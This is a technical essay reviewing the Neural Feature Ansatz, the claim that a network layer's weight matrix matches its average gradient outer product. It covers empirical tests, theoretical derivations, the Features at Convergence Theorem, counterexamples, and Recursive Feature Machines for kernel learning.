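The starting weights are random and unrelated to the task, so it arguably makes sense to subtract them when testing a claim about what a network learns. But the tested claim is then narrower than the stated one, because it concerns the change in the weights rather than the final weights.

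The subtraction also weakens one of the paper's controls. To show that the weights had moved during training, Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared each trained NFM with the NFM before training. On the image tasks they found correlations between 0.0003 and 0.43. These low values are weaker evidence of movement because the starting weights had already been subtracted from one side of the comparison.

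Further experiments on the 121 tables varied the set-up. With one hidden layer of 256 units, smaller starting weights gave higher correlations across a range of standard deviations from $10^{-1}$ to $10^{-8}$. With five hidden layers, narrower networks gave higher correlations across widths from 64 to 1,024. With default starting weights, a width of 64 and the Adam optimiser, the median correlation was above 0.65 in every layer for four other nonlinear functions, including the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent. (These networks differed from those in the main test in several ways at once, so the lower figure is not due to the starting weights alone.)

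Radhakrishnan and colleagues treat the effects of width and starting scale as evidence for the ansatz. Very wide networks can behave like kernel machines with a fixed kernel, and small starting weights encourage feature learning, so the match is closest where the most feature learning happens. Their interpretation seems right, but it also means a high correlation in one network doesn't guarantee a high correlation in another that started from larger weights.

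A follow-up paper, *Feature learning as alignment* (2024), defined the neural feature correlation as the correlation between a layer's NFM and its AGOP, and restated the ansatz as the claim that this correlation is approximately 1. It then defined a centred version, which makes the subtraction explicit by replacing $W$ with $\Delta$ in both $W^\top W$ and $W^\top QW$. According to the paper, this centred correlation drives the overall match. The paper also introduced a change to the optimiser that greatly increases the correlation at a chosen layer and improves the features learned there. This is stronger evidence than a correlation measured after training, because the experimenters intervened on the match and the features improved.

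### Convolutional, recurrent and language models

Image networks usually have convolutional layers, which apply one small weight matrix to every patch of the image. For patches of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, the NFM of the first layer is only 27 by 27. *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) adapted the ansatz to these layers by taking gradients with respect to each patch and summing the outer products over all patches and images.

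They tested it on AlexNet and all the VGG and ResNet networks available in the PyTorch software library. These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The correlation was above 0.9 in every layer of AlexNet and VGG13. To save computation, they tested only the first layer of each block in the ResNets. Correlations were lower in randomly initialised ResNets than in trained ones, so the shared factor $W$ does not fully explain the agreement.

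These results partly address the worry about starting weights, because nobody had chosen the downloaded networks' starting scale to suit the ansatz. Beaglehole and colleagues did use a small starting scale, $10^{-4}$, when they trained a network called SimpleNet on five datasets, and again found consistently high correlations. In smaller networks on ten datasets, larger patches lowered the correlation slightly, and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, raised it.

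In early layers of VGG11 and AlexNet, the patch-based NFM and AGOP both pick out the edges of objects. Researchers already knew that the first layers of image networks learn edge detectors. The new observation is that the gradients of the whole network lead to the same detectors.

The journal version, *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues), appeared in *Science* in March 2024. It extended the claim to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time, and to language models based on the transformer, the architecture behind current chatbots. Mikhail Belkin, one of its four authors, said in a UC San Diego press statement, *How do neural networks learn?*, that the mechanism explains "at least some" of how networks pay attention selectively.

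### Spurious features and pruning

A spurious feature accompanies the right answer in the training data without being a reason for it. If a network relies on such a feature, changing it strongly changes the prediction, so the feature has large entries in the AGOP. Under the ansatz, the first layer's weights amplify the feature. Radhakrishnan and colleagues checked this on the photographs of trucks and planes with a coloured star in the corner. The diagonals of both the NFM and the AGOP were concentrated on the star, which covered only 7 by 8 pixels of a 96-by-96 photograph.

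In another experiment, Radhakrishnan and colleagues joined photographs from CIFAR-10 to handwritten digits from MNIST, making 50,000 images in which either half could indicate the class. The first layer's NFM was concentrated on the digit, and its correlation with the AGOP was 0.85. They connect the concentration on the digit with simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to use the simplest feature that works.

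The ansatz doesn't really explain why the network came to rely on the digit over other features. The digit's pixels change the output most in a network that already relies on the digit, so both matrices describe that reliance only after it has formed. That description is still useful to someone auditing the network.

The lipstick classifier is the most realistic case, since nobody had planted a feature in its 40,000 training photographs. Replacing the eye region marked by the AGOP reduced its accuracy far more than replacing the lips, which was the evidence that it relied on the eyes. But replacing more pixels tends to remove more information whatever they show, so the comparison is only fair if the two regions are similar in size. The paper's figure caption also lists five hidden layers for this network while its methods section lists two, which matters to anyone repeating the experiment.

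If the first layer amplifies only a few pixels, the rest may be unnecessary. To test this, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on several CelebA tasks and kept only the 2% of pixel values (553 of 27,648) with the largest entries on the NFM's diagonal. They then trained new networks of the same design, starting from random weights, on the masked photographs, and test accuracy consistently rose.

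The same experiment with Recursive Feature Machines, which use the AGOP directly, gave gains of 1.6 to 3.8 points on six tasks. On the glasses task, accuracy rose from 90.92% to 94.06% with 1.42% of the pixels.

The paper seems to overstate this result by presenting it as direct evidence for the lottery ticket hypothesis, the claim that a randomly initialised network contains a smaller network that would do as well if trained alone. Tests of the hypothesis usually remove individual weights, whereas this experiment removed inputs and then drew new starting weights. It shows that the diagonal is useful for selecting pixels, and that a network generalises better when it has fewer irrelevant pixels to fit.

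### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The early tests compared the AGOP with the NFM but didn't test any rival formula. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*. Their formula, FACT, is exact for a network trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) until its loss gradient is zero. They trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with standard starting weights, and compared both formulas with the NFM without subtracting anything from it. Averaged over five runs, FACT generally correlated better with the NFM at the end of training than the AGOP did.

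For most of training on CIFAR-10, however, FACT's correlation with the NFM was low, and it rose sharply only near the end. Boix-Adsera and colleagues accept that the ansatz usually holds, but they constructed a small network for which it fails almost completely. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) gives further counterexamples, including networks that fit their training data arbitrarily closely.

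The choice of optimiser may also matter. In *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, Kumar (2026) studied Muon, an optimiser that moves the weights equally far along every direction in which the gradient is not zero. Kumar trained networks on data from a "teacher" network, so the relevant directions were known in advance. In all 33 configurations, the top eigenvectors of the AGOP lined up with the teacher's directions or were still moving towards them, even when the training loss had stopped improving.

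The weights did not necessarily concentrate in the same directions. Kumar points out that this doesn't in itself contradict the ansatz, because two matrices can have the right top eigenvectors while much of their total weight is in other directions. But it is a reason not to use the size of a network's weights as a substitute for its AGOP.

Nyström tested a weaker claim, that the two matrices have the same eigenvectors, with no condition on their eigenvalues. In experiments on synthetic data and two regression benchmarks, the agreement depended on the layer and on the scale of the weights, and Nyström concludes that it is not a universal consequence of training. Wider networks came closer to sharing eigenvectors, whereas Radhakrishnan and colleagues had found higher correlations in narrower ones. These results are compatible because correlation and shared eigenvectors are different measures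 of agreement. For example, a multiple of the identity matrix shares eigenvectors with every symmetric matrix but is proportional to very few of them.

Nyström also rescaled adjacent layers without changing the network's initial function. To see how this affects the ansatz, suppose a ReLU layer has two neurons with weights $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so its NFM has diagonal entries 1 and 1. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes no predictions, so the AGOP at the layer's input stays the same. But the NFM's diagonal entries become 100 and 1. The same function can therefore satisfy the ansatz with one set of weights and violate it with another, so any reason for the match must lie in how training distributes weight between the layers.

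## Why would weights match gradients, and when do they not?

Researchers have derived the match between a layer's neural feature matrix (NFM) and its AGOP under several sets of assumptions. The NFM is $W^\top W$ and the AGOP is $G = W^\top Q W$, where $Q$ is the average outer product of the gradients with respect to the layer's output. A derivation therefore has to show why including $Q$ changes the matrix so little.

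### One example, or one step

Suppose that $f(x) = g(Bx)$, where $B$ is the first layer's weight matrix, and that training changes only $B$. This covers any network with a fully connected first layer, since $g$ can contain all the later ones. With a single training example $(x,y)$, squared error and learning rate $\eta$, each step of gradient descent is

$$B_{t+1} = B_t + \eta\,\bigl(y - g(B_t x)\bigr)\,\nabla g(B_t x)\, x^\top .$$

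Whatever $g$ is, the update is a column vector multiplied by $x^\top$. If $B$ starts at zero, then after $t$ steps $B_t = a_t x^\top$ for some vector $a_t$, and the NFM is $\lVert a_t\rVert^2\, xx^\top$. The gradient of $f$ at any point $z$ is $B_t^\top \nabla g(B_t z)$, which is a multiple of $x$, so its outer product is also a multiple of $xx^\top$. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved this as the simplest case of the ansatz.

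The argument works only if the weights start at zero. Otherwise the NFM also contains $B_0^\top B_0$, a term from the initial weights that is unrelated to the task. Radhakrishnan and colleagues argue that this term both disturbs the match and makes the learned features worse, and that the ansatz therefore characterises feature learning precisely. This reasoning risks being circular, because a network that violates the ansatz then counts as one that has not fully learned features.

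With many examples, a single step from zero still works if $g(0)=0$ and $\nabla g(0) \neq 0$. Every example then has the same gradient $\nabla g(0)$, and

$$B_1 = \eta\,\nabla g(0)\sum_i y_i x_i^\top .$$

Both matrices are multiples of $vv^\top$ with $v = \sum_i y_i x_i$. From the second step on, the gradients differ between examples, so the argument no longer holds.

The same paper has two more results for linear networks with one hidden layer and one output. Both assume that the first layer starts at zero, the output weights start random and independent, and the hidden layer is infinitely wide. The NFM then equals the AGOP after any number of training steps if the output weights stay fixed, and after two steps if they are also trained.

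In all four results, $B$ is one column multiplied by one row, the case in which algebra alone guarantees the match. The results therefore don't test the relative sizes of several directions. They also can't show which power of the AGOP is right, because every power of $vv^\top$ is a multiple of $vv^\top$.

### Deep linear networks and the exponent

A deep linear network has no nonlinear function between its layers:

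$$f(x) = W_L W_{L-1}\cdots W_1 x .$$

A deep linear network computes only linear functions, but its training still involves $L$ interacting matrices, so theorists use it to study the effect of depth. Its Jacobian is $J = W_L\cdots W_1$ at every input, so its AGOP is $J^\top J$.

Tansley and colleagues start from layers that are balanced, meaning that $W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1} = W_l W_l^\top$ for each pair of neighbours. In a balanced network, each layer amplifies most the directions in which the layer below produces its largest outputs, and by the same factors. For three layers, substituting from the inside outwards gives

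$$\begin{aligned} G &= W_1^\top W_2^\top (W_3^\top W_3) W_2 W_1 \\ &= W_1^\top W_2^\top (W_2 W_2^\top) W_2 W_1 = W_1^\top (W_2^\top W_2)^2 W_1 \\ &= W_1^\top (W_1 W_1^\top)^2 W_1 = (W_1^\top W_1)^3 . \end{aligned}$$

With $L$ layers, the same steps give $G = (W_1^\top W_1)^L$, or

$$W_1^\top W_1 = G^{1/L}.$$

The exponent arises because stretching compounds across layers. If each of the $L$ layers stretches a signal by a factor of $s$, the whole network stretches it by $s^L$. The corresponding eigenvalue is $s^2$ in the first layer's NFM and $s^{2L}$ in the AGOP. For example, if the AGOP of a five-layer network has eigenvalues 1,024 and 1, the NFM has eigenvalues 4 and 1.

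Balance survives training under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let $D$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to $J$. By the chain rule,

$$W_{l+1}^\top \frac{dW_{l+1}}{dt} = \frac{dW_l}{dt} W_l^\top ,$$

because both sides equal $-(W_L\cdots W_{l+1})^\top D\,(W_l\cdots W_1)^\top$. Adding each side to its transpose shows that $W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}$ and $W_l W_l^\top$ change at the same rate, so the difference between them never changes. A network that starts balanced stays balanced, and one that starts unbalanced stays unbalanced.

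Ordinary random starting weights are unbalanced, but weight decay of strength $\lambda$ shrinks the imbalance in proportion to $e^{-2\lambda t}$. Tansley and colleagues proved that the gap between the NFM and $G^{1/L}$ then shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2\lambda t/L}$. This guarantee weakens with depth, and deeper networks did align more slowly in their experiments.

Applying the same algebra to the part of the network from layer $l$ onwards gives layer $l$ the exponent $1/(L-l+1)$. The original ansatz uses the AGOP itself at every layer, which in this model is correct only for the last layer, where the exponent is 1. Mallinar and colleagues use the square root of the AGOP for networks with one hidden layer, which matches the exponent of $1/2$ for the first layer when $L=2$.

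It isn't clear who found the general exponent first. Boix-Adsera and colleagues credit *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy, 2024), but Tansley and colleagues present it as their own extension of a two-layer result from the *Science* paper.

The exponent matters only for networks with several outputs. With one output, $W_L$ has one row, so balance makes every layer below it respond to a single direction too.

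Tansley and colleagues tested the exponent on synthetic data with 20 inputs and five relevant directions. Their networks had several linear layers followed by one ReLU layer, and they measured the AGOP of the linear part. With balanced initialization, the best exponent was $1/L$ with or without weight decay. With PyTorch's default initialization, it was $1/L$ only if the weight decay was large enough. In one run with five linear layers, the cosine similarity between the NFM and $G^{1/5}$ reached 1.000. But it was already 0.915 before training, so a score of 0.9 in this setup would not be evidence that training had aligned the two matrices.

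### Random upper layers

Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved one theorem for deep networks with nonlinear layers. It assumes ReLU layers, standard normal inputs, and infinitely wide hidden layers above the first. The first layer's weights $W_1$ can be anything, but all the weights above it must be random and independent with mean zero. The outer product of the gradients, averaged over inputs and output weights, then equals $W_1^\top W_1 / k_1$, where $k_1$ is the number of neurons in the first layer.

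The proof also assumes gradient independence, which means that one can replace each weight matrix with a fresh random copy when calculating the gradient. In a real network, the same weights determine which ReLUs are active and carry the gradient backward, so the gradient is related to which ReLUs are active. Theorists often make this assumption for very wide networks with random weights, and earlier work had proved it for fully connected ReLU networks.

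Under these assumptions, $Q$ is a multiple of the identity matrix. The gradients reaching two different first-layer neurons pass through independent weights with mean zero, so the gradients are uncorrelated and the off-diagonal entries of $Q$ are zero. Each neuron is active on half of the inputs, so the diagonal entries are equal.

The theorem does not involve training, so it holds equally well if $W_1$ is random. To extend it to deeper layers, Radhakrishnan and colleagues train the network one layer at a time. They train the first layer, freeze it, apply the theorem to the second layer while all the layers above are still random, and continue upwards. Ordinary training updates all the layers together, so the upper ones don't stay random. Even training one layer at a time does not fully match the theorem's assumptions, because training $W_1$ through a particular draw of the upper weights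 makes $W_1$ depend on that draw. The theorem keeps $W_1$ fixed and averages over many draws, so it describes an ensemble of networks better than a single one.

The exponent here is 1, not $1/L$, because random upper layers treat all directions alike on average, so the first layer alone determines which directions matter. In a balanced network, the upper layers have learned to weight directions the same way as the first layer, which compounds the effect. Real networks probably fall between these two cases, and if so, no single exponent will fit every architecture and training method.

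### Gradient descent builds weights from gradients

An experiment in *Feature learning as alignment* shows that random upper layers do not fully explain the match in trained networks. A network learned to predict $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_3x_4 + x_4x_5 + x_5x_1$ from normally distributed inputs, most of them irrelevant. After training, the first layer's NFM and AGOP had a cosine similarity of 0.93, although $Q$ was far from the identity (the standard deviation of its eigenvalues was 5.9 times their mean). Replacing $Q$ with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors reduced the similarity to 0.53. A network trained on photographs of celebrities gave the same result. The match therefore depends on the particular eigenvectors of $Q$, which line up with the directions in which $W$ produces its largest outputs.

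The paper's explanation is that gradient descent builds the weights out of the same vectors that make up $Q$. For training example $i$, let $h_i$ be the layer's input, $p_i$ the gradient of the network's output with respect to the layer's output $Wh_i$, and $r_i$ the residual, the correct answer minus the prediction. For squared error and one output, up to a constant,

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = \sum_i r_i\, p_i h_i^\top, \qquad Q = \frac1n\sum_i p_i p_i^\top .$$

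After a short time $t$, the change in the weights is about $\Delta = t\sum_i r_i p_i h_i^\top$. Collect the dot products $p_i^\top p_j$ in a matrix $\mathcal K$, which the paper calls the pre-activation tangent kernel. An entry of $\mathcal K$ is large and positive if the same changes in the layer's output would raise the prediction on both examples. Then

$$\Delta^\top\Delta = t^2\sum_{i,j} r_i r_j\, \mathcal K_{ij}\; h_i h_j^\top, \qquad \Delta^\top Q\,\Delta = \frac{t^2}{n}\sum_{i,j} r_i r_j\, (\mathcal K^2)_{ij}\; h_i h_j^\top .$$

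The two sums differ only in that one contains $\mathcal K$ and the other $\mathcal K^2$. These have the same eigenvectors. If the nonzero eigenvalues of $\mathcal K$ are all equal, then $\mathcal K^2$ is a multiple of $\mathcal K$ and the match is exact. Otherwise, squaring makes the larger eigenvalues larger relative to the smaller ones, and the match is approximate.

*Feature learning as alignment* proves a perfect match in one limiting case, at the start of training. The network has one infinitely wide hidden layer and initially outputs zero. The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in many dimensions, with more examples than dimensions but fewer than the dimension squared. In this limit, a constant matrix dominates $\mathcal K$, and both sums become multiples of $vv^\top$, where $v = \sum_i y_i x_i$. This matrix has a single direction, $v$, and is the same one as in the one-step result.

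The theorem also requires the target to have a linear part, so that $v$ does not average to zero. The target in the paper's experiment is a sum of products with no linear part, so the theorem does not explain the 0.93.

The early match is not guaranteed either. The same paper constructs data on which $\mathcal K$ and $\mathcal K^2$ lead to very different matrices. In a test on a network that squares its hidden activations, with 1,024 each of inputs, neurons and examples, the initial correlation fell as the data became more adversarial, closely following the paper's calculation from random matrix theory.

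The evidence for later stages of training is experimental. Across fully connected, convolutional and attention layers, the correlation computed from $\Delta$ alone was high early in training. In most settings, the correlation for the full weights approached that level as $\Delta$ outgrew the starting weights. This also helps explain why the ansatz holds better when the starting weights are small. In a ReLU network without normalisation layers, shrinking the starting weights is equivalent to enlarging the training answers, so the weights have to move further to fit them.

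The paper's modified optimiser has a similar effect without small starting weights. It rescales each layer's gradient to a fixed length, so the layer keeps moving at a set speed however small its gradient becomes. The experiment on the sum-of-products task used a speed of 500 for the first layer and 0.002 for the other two. The first-layer correlation came close to 1 at every starting scale tested, whereas ordinary training from large weights left the NFM close to the identity matrix, with little sign of the relevant inputs. The extreme difference in speeds makes this an unusual way to train a network.

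### The Features at Convergence Theorem

Boix-Adsera and colleagues start from the end of training instead. Suppose the network minimises the average loss plus weight decay,

$$\frac1n\sum_i \ell_i + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2 + \dots,$$

where the dots stand for the decay on the other layers. If training has converged, the gradient with respect to $W$ is zero:

$$\lambda W + \frac1n\sum_i \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial (Wh_i)}\, h_i^\top = 0 .$$

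Multiply from the left by $W^\top$. By the chain rule, $W^\top$ turns the loss gradient at the layer's output into the loss gradient at its input, $\nabla_h \ell_i$. Rearranging gives the Features at Convergence Theorem, or FACT:

$$W^\top W = -\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_i \nabla_h \ell_i\; h_i^\top .$$

For example, let $f(x) = wx$ be a model with one weight, trained on the single example $x=1$, $y=1$ with the loss $\tfrac12(wx-y)^2$ and $\lambda = 0.25$. The best weight is $w = 0.8$, so the prediction is 0.2 too low. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is $-0.2 \times 0.8 = -0.16$, and dividing it by $-\lambda = -0.25$ gives 0.64, which is $w^2$.

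Weight decay always leaves an error like this, and the formula depends on the ratio of the error to $\lambda$. The formula is undefined when $\lambda = 0$ and very sensitive to incomplete training when $\lambda$ is small. For example, dividing by $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ multiplies any leftover gradient by 10,000. This sensitivity is probably why FACT matched the weights poorly for most of training in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Boix-Adsera and colleagues say there is no reason to expect a match before the network fits its training data.

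FACT applies to any weight matrix that multiplies activations, regardless of the loss or the rest of the network, and has no exponent to choose. But it requires weight decay and convergence, whereas the ansatz is supposed to hold throughout training and without weight decay. Computing FACT also requires the correct answers, the loss and the value of $\lambda$, while computing the AGOP requires only a predictor and some inputs.

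FACT is also limited as an explanation of what networks learn. Both sides of the formula depend on $W$, and it holds at every point where the gradient is zero, including points with poor predictions, so it can't explain why training ends at one such point and not another. Boix-Adsera and colleagues describe FACT as a straightforward modification of the conditions for a stationary point.

On deep linear networks with 10 inputs and 5 outputs, FACT had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 with the first layer's NFM at every depth tested. The AGOP's similarity was also close to 1, but only with the exponent $1/L$. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, FACT generally had a higher similarity than both the AGOP and a variant that uses gradients of the loss in place of gradients of the output. These comparisons are uneven because FACT has to hold once training converges, while the AGOP has no such guarantee. A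 high score for FACT therefore confirms that training converged.

The condition behind FACT also shows why the ansatz often holds at the end of training. For squared error and one output, it can be rewritten as

$$W = \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_i r_i\, p_i h_i^\top ,$$

which has the same form as the first update in the alignment account. The same algebra then applies to the final weights, with no starting weights to subtract:

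$$W^\top W = \frac{1}{n^2\lambda^2}\sum_{i,j} r_i r_j\,\mathcal K_{ij}\,h_ih_j^\top, \qquad G = \frac{1}{n^3\lambda^2}\sum_{i,j} r_i r_j\,(\mathcal K^2)_{ij}\,h_ih_j^\top .$$

At convergence, the match again depends on whether $\mathcal K$ and $\mathcal K^2$ weight pairs of examples similarly. Boix-Adsera and colleagues derive a parallel result for kernel machines, where the two formulas are also the same sum over pairs and differ only in their similarity factors. On arithmetic modulo 61, the two factors were nearly proportional ($R^2 = 0.987$).

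### Where the ansatz fails

Tansley and colleagues give a counterexample small enough to check by hand. The target is $\max(x_1,0) + \max(x_2,0)$, with inputs equally likely to fall in each quadrant. A network with two ReLU neurons, one per input, computes it exactly. Each input affects the output half of the time, and both do a quarter of the time, so

$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \frac14\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

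No power of $G$ is diagonal, so no exponent makes the two proportional. Rescaling the neurons doesn't help either, because the NFM stays diagonal.

How badly the ansatz fails here depends on the measure. The two matrices have a cosine similarity of 0.89, but their Pearson correlation, the measure used in the original tests, is exactly 1, because subtracting the mean from each matrix makes them proportional. The ansatz can therefore fail even when the Pearson correlation is perfect.

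A wider network can compute the same function and satisfy the ansatz. Adding a third neuron with incoming weights $(1,1)$ and an outgoing weight of zero leaves every prediction unchanged but turns the NFM into $4G$. Weight decay would remove such a neuron, since the neuron adds to the penalty without reducing the error.

A weaker form of agreement, in only the number of relevant directions, may be more robust. Tansley and colleagues trained ordinary ReLU networks with two to five layers on targets with five relevant directions out of 20. At every depth, the first layer's weights were concentrated in about five directions, more clearly with 8,192 examples than with 2,048. This is enough to estimate how many directions matter, but not to rank them.

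Boix-Adsera and colleagues constructed a case in which the ranking is reversed. The target is $0.02\,x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$. All but one in 100,000 inputs are the point $(1,1,0,0)$, and the rest are spread over a grid. At the common point the gradient is $(0.02, 0.02, 0, 0)$, so the diagonal entries of the AGOP for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are about 0.0004. The term $x_3x_4$ has a coefficient 50 times as large, but it affects the output only on the rare inputs, so the diagonal entries for $x_3$ and $x_4$ are only about 0.00002.

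The sizes of the weights depend on the target's coefficients rather than on the frequencies. Weight decay favours the smallest weights that compute this target, and with those weights the NFM's diagonal entries for $x_3$ and $x_4$ are about 14 times as large as those for $x_1$ and $x_2$. Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained a network of width 10, with squared activations, for a million steps on this problem. The AGOP's cosine similarity with the NFM was below 0.068, while FACT's was 0.994. They also proved that, for any fixed power of the AGOP, suitable choices of the coefficient, the frequency and the weight decay make its similarity with the NFM arbitrarily close to zero.

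Real data are rarely this lopsided, but features that matter a lot on only a few inputs are fairly common, and they could cause a milder version of the same mismatch. The AGOP isn't wrong in this example, since the output responds only to $x_1$ and $x_2$ on almost every input.

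## How can a kernel machine learn features this way?

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used the AGOP to let kernel machines adapt their measure of similarity to the task. Their algorithm, the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), fits a kernel machine, computes its AGOP, uses that matrix to update the similarity measure, and fits the machine again.

### The algorithm

The kernel contains an adjustable matrix $M$, which has one row and one column per input and no negative eigenvalues:

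$$K_M(x,z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-z\rVert_M}{L}\right), \qquad \lVert x-z\rVert_M = \sqrt{(x-z)^\top M (x-z)} .$$

The constant $L$ is the bandwidth. If $M$ is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary Laplace kernel. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Set $M = I$.
2. Fit $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i K_M(x_i,x)$ to the training examples, with $\alpha = (K_M + \lambda I)^{-1}y$.
3. Compute the AGOP of $f$ over the training examples and set $M$ equal to it.
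4. Go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

A neural network updates its features and its predictor together, so early in training it updates the features using a poor predictor. RFM fits the predictor fully before updating the features, and it does not need backpropagation.

To see what $M$ does, write it in terms of its eigenvectors $v_j$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_j$. The squared distance becomes

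$$\lVert x-z\rVert_M^2 = \sum_j \lambda_j \bigl(v_j^\top(x-z)\bigr)^2 ,$$

so a difference along $v_j$ counts $\sqrt{\lambda_j}$ times. Suppose the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01, and $L=1$. Two examples one unit apart along the first eigenvector have a similarity of 0.37, while two examples one unit apart along the second have a similarity of 0.90. The machine treats the second pair as nearly the same input. It can therefore combine the evidence from examples that differ only in ways that don't matter, which has much the same effect as having more data.

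The first round has to find the relevant directions with a kernel that treats all directions alike. A case with four training examples shows how this is possible. Put them at the corners of a square, $(\pm1,\pm1)$, let the correct answer be $x_1$, and take $L=2$ and $\lambda=0$. The fitted coefficients are 1.32 for the two examples with answer 1 and −1.32 for the other two. The AGOP of this fit is

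$$G \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.127 & 0\\ 0 & 0.017\end{pmatrix}.$$

The output's mean squared slope is already 7.6 times as large along $x_1$ as along $x_2$. The kernel weighted the two inputs equally, but the coefficients depend on the answers, which vary only with $x_1$. Rescaling $G$ so that its largest entry is 1 and using it as $M$ for a second round raises the ratio to 10.9.

The Laplace kernel has a sharp peak at each training example, so its gradient is undefined there. *xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the algorithm for tables of data, therefore omits each example's own contribution when computing the gradient at that example.

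The full gradient is

$$\nabla f(x) = -\frac1L\, M\sum_i \alpha_i K_M(x_i,x)\,\frac{x-x_i}{\lVert x-x_i\rVert_M} .$$

Because $M$ multiplies the whole sum, if a direction has eigenvalue zero in $M$, the next fit has zero slope along it, and its eigenvalue in the next $M$ is also zero. RFM can therefore never recover a direction that it has removed completely, which is one reason to choose its settings carefully. Existing proofs that the loop finds the right directions rely on specific assumptions.

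### Bandwidth, ridge term and rounds

The bandwidth $L$ determines how far each training example's influence extends. When $L$ is small, similarity falls off quickly and the prediction depends on the nearest examples. Increasing $L$ makes the prediction smoother because distant examples contribute more. Multiplying $M$ by 4 has the same effect as halving $L$, so the effective bandwidth changes between rounds if the overall size of the AGOP changes. Beaglehole and colleagues prevent this by dividing $M$ by its largest entry after each round.

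The ridge term $\lambda$ matters most when the answers are noisy. A machine that fits noisy answers exactly needs steep slopes between neighbouring examples with different answers, and those slopes enter the AGOP even if they run along irrelevant directions. A larger $\lambda$ flattens them, but too large a value also flattens the slopes that carry information. In their main test on tabular data, Radhakrishnan and colleagues kept $L$ at 10 and tried five values of $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 10.

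More rounds don't always help, because errors in one round's AGOP carry over into the next fit. The usual remedy is to measure the error on held-out validation data after each round and keep the coefficients and matrix from the round with the lowest error. Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran five rounds, and Beaglehole and colleagues describe ten or fewer as typical.

RFM can also use the square root of the AGOP as $M$, which makes the reweighting of the inputs milder. Another option is to keep only the diagonal of $M$, so that RFM can rescale individual inputs but not combine them. This suits tables whose columns have separate meanings, such as age and income.

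### Cost

Fitting the kernel machine requires a matrix of similarities between all pairs of examples. With 100,000 examples, the matrix has ten billion entries and takes up 40 gigabytes of memory at four bytes per entry. Doubling the number of examples multiplies the memory by four and the time for an exact solution by about eight. Radhakrishnan and colleagues computed exact solutions for up to about 100,000 examples. For larger datasets they used EigenPro, an iterative method that finds an approximate solution.

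The computation needed for the AGOP grows with the number of inputs $d$. Each of the $n$ gradients is a sum over $n$ examples, so computing them all takes about $n^2d$ operations, and averaging their outer products takes another $nd^2$. This adds little to the computation for the fit when the data is a table with 30 columns. It adds much more for the celebrity photographs, which have 27,648 inputs, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues averaged the outer products over at most 20,000 examples. Every round repeats both the fit and the AGOP.

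### The original results

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested RFM on the 121 tabular classification tasks they had used for the ansatz. An earlier study had compared 179 methods on these tasks, and the best was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

| Method | Average accuracy | Tasks within 95% of the best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RFM | 85.37% | 86.0% |
| Laplace kernel, no feature learning | 83.76% | 74.4% |
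| Neural tangent kernel | 82.70% | 68.6% |
| Random forest | 81.96% | 68.6% |
| Neural network | 79.37% | 53.7% |

On a server with two Titan Xp graphics cards, RFM took 40 minutes for all the tasks and the neural networks took five hours.

Most of RFM's lead over neural networks in the table seems to come from the Laplace kernel itself. The plain kernel was already 4.4 points ahead, and feature learning added another 1.6. Feature learning helped more on tasks with many irrelevant inputs and, generally, on larger datasets. On SVHN, where the goal is to read the central digit of a house number and ignore its neighbours, RFM was about 10 points more accurate than the Laplace kernel.

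On a second tabular benchmark, RFM was close to XGBoost, a widely used implementation of gradient-boosted trees, which are many small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. RFM's average classification accuracy was 83.84%, against 83.63% for XGBoost. On regression tasks, XGBoost was slightly ahead, with an average $R^2$ (the share of variance in the answers that the predictions account for) of 0.780 against 0.776. RFM used 3,600 hours of computing, and the other methods used 20,000.

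Radhakrishnan and colleagues also compared RFM's features with those of a neural network on 12 CelebA tasks, such as detecting glasses, hats and smiles. For each task, they correlated the top eigenvector of RFM's matrix with the top eigenvector of the first layer's neural feature matrix in a trained network with two hidden layers. The correlation was at least 0.995 in every task. Like the network, RFM relied more on the eyes than on the lips to detect lipstick. Replacing the eyes in the test photographs lowered RFM's accuracy by 39%, and replacing the lips lowered it by 6%.

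The correlations are striking, but they are weaker evidence for the recursive part of the algorithm than they seem, because RFM ran for only one round on these tasks. Its matrix was therefore the AGOP of an ordinary Laplace kernel machine. The comparison also covers only one direction per task. On two-class tasks, that direction may be close to something simpler, such as the difference between the average photographs of the two classes. It would be useful to know how well that difference correlates with the network's eigenvector.

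### xRFM

Beaglehole and colleagues adapted RFM to tabular data in two ways. First, they widened the choice of kernels. The original kernel uses straight-line distance, which rotating the data does not change, so in the first round it cannot favour individual columns. Decision trees split on one column at a time, which may be why they do so well on tables. Their version, xRFM, also tries kernels that add up differences column by column, and both the full AGOP and its diagonal.

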